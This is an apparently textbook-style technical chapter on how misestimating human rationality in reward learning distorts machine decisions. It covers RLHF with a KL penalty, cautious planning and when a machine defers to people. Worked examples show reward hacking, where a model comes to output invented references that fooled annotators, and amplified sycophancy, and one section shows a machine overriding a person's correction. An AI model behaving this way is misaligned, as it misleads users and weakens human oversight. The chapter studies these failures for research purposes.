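A wrong β̂ harms nobody until a machine acts on the inferred reward, and the harm then depends on how the machine uses it. If the machine simply maximises the inferred reward, only the ranking of its options matters. But many machines also weigh the reward against something else, such as a training penalty, an electricity bill or the risk of being wrong. The size of the reward then matters too, so even an error that only rescales it can make the machine behave worse. (The worked examples are original calculations unless the text names a source.)

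### How much a maximiser can lose

Let a be the option with the highest inferred reward and b the truly best option. A machine that picks a has a regret of r*(b) − r*(a). Since r̂(a) is at least as high as r̂(b),

r*(b) − r*(a) ≤ [r*(b) − r*(a)] − [r̂(b) − r̂(a)].

The regret is therefore at most the error in the inferred difference between these two options. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026) apply this argument in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* to a planner who minimises the estimated total cost to N people. If each person's estimated cost differences are accurate to within ε, the planner's choice costs at most Nε more than the best one.

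If we know only that each option's reward is accurate to within ε, the difference can be wrong by 2ε. In a sequential task the errors add up over the steps, which gives the standard bound

regret ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ).

The first bound can be nearly exact. In an earlier example, options A, B and C were worth 0, 1 and 2, but the learner inferred 0, 2 and 1.9. C is truly worth 1 more than B, but the inferred difference is −0.1, so the bound is 1 − (−0.1) = 1.1. The machine chooses B, which has the highest inferred value, and loses 1.

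The standard bound is almost useless when the error only rescales the reward. In the gate and garden example, a learner that doubled the coefficient halved the prizes of 3, 5 and 1. The largest error is 2.5, so with γ = 0.9 the bound allows a regret of 50. The best plan is worth only 4.5, and the machine still follows it, so its actual regret is zero.

We can tighten the bound by rescaling r̂ before measuring the error, because multiplying r̂ by a positive number doesn't change what the machine picks. If the learner has only rescaled the reward, multiplying r̂ by β̂/β* reduces the error to 0. Any error that rescaling can't remove comes from distortions of the reward, and only these distortions can reorder the options.

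Rescaling the reward does change the best policy if the machine also maximises an entropy bonus, because the bonus doesn't scale with the reward. Villin and colleagues, who count the bonus as part of the value, show that the loss then also depends on the environment. The same error causes a larger loss in environments where the best policy is sensitive to the parts of the reward that the demonstrations revealed least about.

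### Training with a KL penalty

Language-model training has a similar fixed term. A model that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit errors in it, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀ and maximise

E[r̂(y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where y is the model's answer and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) also uses λ for the weight of this penalty. Many other papers call it β, although it has nothing to do with human rationality.

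*Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (2025) derives the best policy as follows:

1. Divide the objective by λ, which doesn't change which policy is best. This leaves E[r̂(y)/λ] − KL(π ‖ π₀).
2. Combine the two terms into one. Apart from a constant, the result is minus the divergence of π from a distribution proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r̂(y)/λ).
3. A divergence is smallest when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is

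π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r̂(y)/λ).

The optimal policy depends only on the ratio of the inferred reward to the KL weight, r̂/λ, so multiplying the reward by k has the same effect as dividing the KL weight by k. By the rescaling identity, assuming rationality β̂ when the true value is β* multiplies the reward by β*/β̂. Training therefore has the same optimal policy as it would with the correct reward and a KL weight of λ · β̂/β*.

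The next table assumes two answers that the starting policy gives equally often, a true gap of 1, β* = 1 and λ = 0.5.

| β̂ | Inferred gap | Equivalent KL weight | Final odds of the better answer | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 2 | 1.6 to 1 | 62.2% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 7.4 to 1 | 88.1% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.125 | about 3,000 to 1 | 99.97% |

When the reward is fit by maximum likelihood, underestimating human rationality makes the policy optimize the learned reward more strongly, although the same error usually makes a Bayesian learner more cautious. Maximum likelihood has no prior to limit the inflated rewards, and the KL penalty stays the same size, so it restrains the policy less.

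If the learned reward ranks the answers correctly, optimizing for it more strongly does no harm, and in this table it helps. Answers that the reward model overrates can cause harm. Suppose the starting model gives a poor answer worth 0 half of the time and a good answer worth 1 almost all the rest of the time. Once in 10,000 times, it gives an answer with invented references, worth −1. Such answers fooled the annotators, so with β̂ = 1 the reward model scores them at 3.

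| β̂ | Good answers | Invented references | Average true reward | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 62.2% | 0.03% | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 87.2% | 1.0% | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| 0.25 | 0.06% | 99.9% | −1.00 | 9.2 |

With β̂ = 4 the model improves less than it could. With β̂ = 0.25 it gives almost nothing but invented references.

Retuning λ removes the error completely. The trained policy depends on β̂ and λ only through their product, so β̂ = 0.25 with λ = 2 gives the same policy as β̂ = 1 with λ = 0.5. The developer doesn't need to know β*, because trying several values of λ and checking the quality of the answers leads to the same policy whatever β̂ is.

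Some methods avoid errors in the reward's overall scale. A developer can have the model write N answers and keep the one with the highest score, since that choice depends only on how the answers rank. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation before training also cancels any overall scale.

Retuning λ does not fully correct for a wrong β̂ if the objective contains another term, such as a penalty for long answers. The error changes the balance between the learned reward and that penalty, while λ only sets how strongly the policy is optimized for their sum.

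### Evidence from over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means that the learned reward keeps rising during training while the true quality stops improving or falls. Some of the studies below vary the KL weight, which by the equivalence above amounts to varying the reward scale, though none of them vary β̂ itself.

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) finds that training with a KL penalty is sensitive to the penalty's weight. Well-tuned runs move away from the starting policy quickly at first and then slowly, while runs with too low a weight eventually over-optimise. Too low a β̂ should have the same effect if the developer keeps the weight λ fixed. The paper also finds that how far a model can safely move differs between model sizes, so a λ that offset a wrong β̂ for one model may not suit another.

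Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus worked much worse. At a learning rate where training with the KL penalty was stable, every model trained with the bonus quickly over-optimised, however large the bonus's weight was.

The formula for the best policy describes the result of training to completion, but real training can deviate from it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) studies reference resets, which repeatedly replace the starting policy in the KL penalty with the current policy. According to the formula, k rounds of this are equivalent to one round with the KL weight divided by k. In the experiments, the two methods reached similar learned rewards, but resets gave a significantly higher true reward.

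*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* similarly states that a higher KL penalty reduces over-optimisation even at the same KL distance, though training may take longer to reach that distance. Under the formula, the penalty would make no difference at a given distance, because changing λ only changes how far the policy moves along a fixed path. Stopping at a fixed distance may therefore not fully cancel the effect of a wrong β̂.

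Changing λ in proportion to the reward is more reliable. If a wrong β̂ multiplies the reward by k and the developer also multiplies λ by k, the whole objective is k times the original. Training then follows the same path, as long as the developer adjusts the step size if necessary.

Reward scale can determine whether a flaw becomes more or less common. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines models that agree with users' false beliefs. Under weak optimisation, sycophancy increases if sycophantic answers score higher on average than honest ones, but when optimisation is strong, the highest-scoring answers of each kind matter most.

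For example, suppose a model gives sycophantic answers 20% of the time before training. With β̂ = β* = 1, all its honest answers score 1, while 90% of its sycophantic answers score 0 and the other 10% score 2. Training with λ = 0.5 then lowers the rate of sycophancy to 17.7%. With β̂ = 4, training lowers it to 15.1%, but with β̂ = 0.25, training raises it to 98.7%, because the model learns to give the few sycophantic answers that people liked best.

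### Weighing the reward against a known cost

A machine may also have to weigh a learned benefit against a penalty that its designer has measured, such as fuel use or time. As in the earlier example of the energy penalty, overestimating rationality can make it skip a worthwhile action. In general, it acts only if the true benefit exceeds β̂/β* times the penalty.

When a machine decides whether to act, overestimating human rationality can do more damage than underestimating it. If the true rationality is β* = 1 and acting has a cost of 0.5, a machine that assumes β̂ = 4 rejects actions with true benefits of up to 2, so it can lose up to 1.5. A machine that assumes β̂ = 0.25 accepts any action with a true benefit above 0.125, so it can lose at most 0.375.

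The comparison changes if the robot decides how much to spend. Suppose t hours of cleaning are worth 2√t to a household, and each hour uses electricity that costs 1. The robot knows the price of electricity but has to infer the value of cleaning, again with β* = 1.

| β̂ | Hours of cleaning | True benefit | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
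| 0.25 | 16 | 8 | 16 | −8 |

For this robot, underestimating rationality is far worse than overestimating it, because the robot keeps cleaning long after the work is no longer worth the electricity. Advice to choose a low β̂ out of caution would therefore be harmful here.

Changing the weight on the cost could correct the mistake, as changing λ did in training. But to find the right weight, the designer has to know what the benefit is worth in the same units as the cost.

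### Payments that fix the scale

Money can provide the common unit. Landolt and colleagues consider an electricity operator who asks households to shift their heating or laundry when power is scarce. Households find it hard to put a price on the inconvenience, so the operator asks them to compare plans. To discourage lying, it bases each household's payment on the other households' estimated costs.

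A household with coefficient β prefers plan a to plan a′ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β · [Δp − Δc])),

where Δp is the extra payment for a and Δc its extra cost to the household. Without payments, the answers reveal only the product β · Δc. This is a problem as soon as the operator adds up costs across households. Suppose shifting its heating costs one household $1 and another $2, but the first has β = 3 per dollar and the second β = 1. An operator that assumes β̂ = 1 for both estimates the costs at $3 and $2, and asks the wrong household to shift.

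Landolt and colleagues assume in their main analysis that the operator knows β. In an appendix, they outline how to estimate it:

1. Ask for comparisons without payments and estimate the product of β and the household's cost parameters.
2. Offer the household the same plan with two different payments. The costs cancel, so the answers depend only on β · Δp, and Δp is known. If the household takes the higher payment 73.1% of the time when the difference is $1, β is 1 per dollar.
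3. Divide the estimate from step 1 by this β.

An error in the second step affects every cost. If the estimate of β is 10% too high, all the cost differences come out 9% too low. With a hundred questions that each have a difference of $1, the estimate has a standard error of about 23% when β is 1. Landolt and colleagues prove that the error shrinks as the number of questions grows, so the guarantees for the operator still hold if people are at least somewhat rational. Their simulations use a known β, so they don't test this procedure.

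Asking people to choose between two payments for the same plan may also measure the wrong rationality coefficient, β. Almost anyone who reads the question will take the higher payment, but may still make mistakes when comparing heating schedules. If β is 10 per dollar for the payments and 1 per dollar for the schedules, and the operator uses 10 for both, it will infer costs that are a tenth of their true size.

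Attaching payments to different plans would be safer. Landolt and colleagues note that any pair of plans could be used in principle, and that they chose identical ones to simplify the analysis. With different plans, the household chooses each plan half of the time when Δp equals Δc, whatever its β. If the household accepts the colder plan in half of its answers when that plan pays $2 more, then the plan's cost to the household is $2 higher. The operator can find this difference without estimating β.

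### Planning under uncertainty

A cautious machine accounts for the reward's uncertainty as well as its mean. Bajgar and colleagues illustrate this with a small gridworld in which only one tile's reward is unknown. The learner's prior for that reward has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. After one demonstration, the learner must choose, from a nearby square, whether to cross that tile on the way to the goal or go around it.

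If the learner values each tile at its average reward under the posterior, crossing is worth 8.0 and going around is worth 5.2, so it crosses. If it subtracts two standard deviations from each tile's average, crossing is worth only 2.7, and the learner goes around.

Each standard deviation thus takes 2.65 off the value of crossing. If the posterior had the same average but were half as wide, crossing would be worth about 5.4 and even the cautious learner would cross. Bajgar and colleagues test only the correct coefficient here, but a β̂ that is too high can narrow a posterior in this way.

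For example, suppose a person chooses 100 times between a tile of unknown reward and a tile known to be worth 0, and picks each one 50 times. With a very wide prior, the learner estimates the unknown tile's reward at 0 whatever β̂ it assumes, but the standard deviation is 0.2/β̂. Suppose also that crossing the unknown tile elsewhere avoids a detour that would reduce the total reward by 1. A learner that subtracts two standard deviations from its estimate values the shortcut at 1 − 0.4/β̂ relative to the detour.

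| β̂ | Standard deviation | Cautious value of the shortcut | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | −0.6 | take the detour |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | take the shortcut |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.9 | take the shortcut |

If β* is 1, the learner with β̂ = 0.25 takes an unnecessary detour, and if β* is 0.25, the learner with β̂ = 1 takes a risk it was designed to avoid.

This example depends on the known tile. If a wrong β̂ multiplied every reward in the posterior by the same number, it would multiply their averages and standard deviations by that number too, and the cautious plan would stay the same. Cautious planning goes wrong when known rewards or the prior fix the sizes of some rewards but not others.

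Bajgar and colleagues also compared average and cautious planning in 100 random gridworlds. They tested QVIRL, AVRIL (an earlier approximation) and ValueWalk (a slower method that samples from the exact posterior). Each cautious policy maximised the average return in the worst 10% of cases under its own method's posterior. A score of 0 matches random behaviour, and 100 matches the best possible policy. The last column uses ValueWalk's posterior for all three methods.

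| Method | Planning | True return | Return in the worst 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | average | 75.4 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk | cautious | 75.8 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL | average | 70.8 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL | cautious | 66.9 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL | average | −22.2 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL | cautious | 36.7 | 14.0 |

AVRIL was badly overconfident. Its 90% intervals contained the true reward only 52% of the time. Cautious planning helped it a great deal, but it still did far worse than the other two methods. The overconfidence came from AVRIL's approximation, not from a wrong β̂. Its average rewards were also inaccurate, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of an overly narrow posterior. It does suggest that cautious planning can't make up for a poor posterior.

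### When to ask and when to defer

A machine that is unsure what a person wants can ask, and its confidence determines when it stops asking. Suppose one of two options, A or B, is worth 1 more to the person than the other, and the machine initially considers either equally likely to be the better one. After watching some choices, the machine can deliver the option it thinks is better, or first hold an interview that settles the question but reduces the person's reward by 0.1. It should skip the interview only if it is more than 90% sure which option is better.

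With β̂ = 1, the machine skips the interview once one option leads by 3 choices. The required lead falls to 1 with β̂ = 4 and rises to 9 with β̂ = 0.25. If β* is 1, acting on a lead of 1 is right only 73.1% of the time and loses 0.17 on average compared with holding the interview. The machine with β̂ = 0.25 also loses in this case, because at a lead of 5 it still holds the interview, which is about 0.09 worse on average than skipping it.

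Poor estimates of uncertainty can also lead a machine to request the wrong demonstrations. When Bajgar and colleagues let each method choose where to request demonstrations, QVIRL did almost as well as ValueWalk, but AVRIL stopped improving after 10 requests. They suggest that, as AVRIL learned, its uncertainty changed too little to guide its requests.

Deferring to a person raises a different problem, because the machine also has to judge how reliable the person's decision will be. A machine that is sure with probability q that A is better can deliver A, or it can let the person choose between A and B. The person picks the better option with probability

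p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β*)).

The machine should defer if p is greater than q, but it uses β̂ to calculate p.

Suppose the machine is 80% sure, based on tests that don't involve the person's choices. If β* is 1 and β̂ is 4, the machine defers because it expects the person to be right 98.2% of the time. The person is actually right 73.1% of the time, so deferring loses 0.07. If β* is 4 and β̂ is 1, the machine overrides a person who would have been right 98.2% of the time, which loses 0.18. In this example, underestimating rationality makes the machine less willing to accept correction.

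Overestimating rationality can have that effect too if the machine's confidence comes from the person's earlier choices. Suppose the machine must be 95% confident before it may act without the person's approval. With β̂ = 4 it reaches 95% after one choice, although at β* = 1 it should wait for a lead of 3.

The two effects can also cancel. If the machine has learned only from earlier choices between A and B, and compares its own judgement with one more choice by the same person, both q and p depend on β̂. With a lead of L choices,

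q = 1 / (1 + exp(−β̂L)),

while p, as the machine calculates it, is the same expression with L = 1. At any positive β̂, the machine therefore defers if neither option leads and acts on its own judgement if one leads by two or more. A wrong β̂ changes how sure the machine is that it has decided correctly, but not what it decides.
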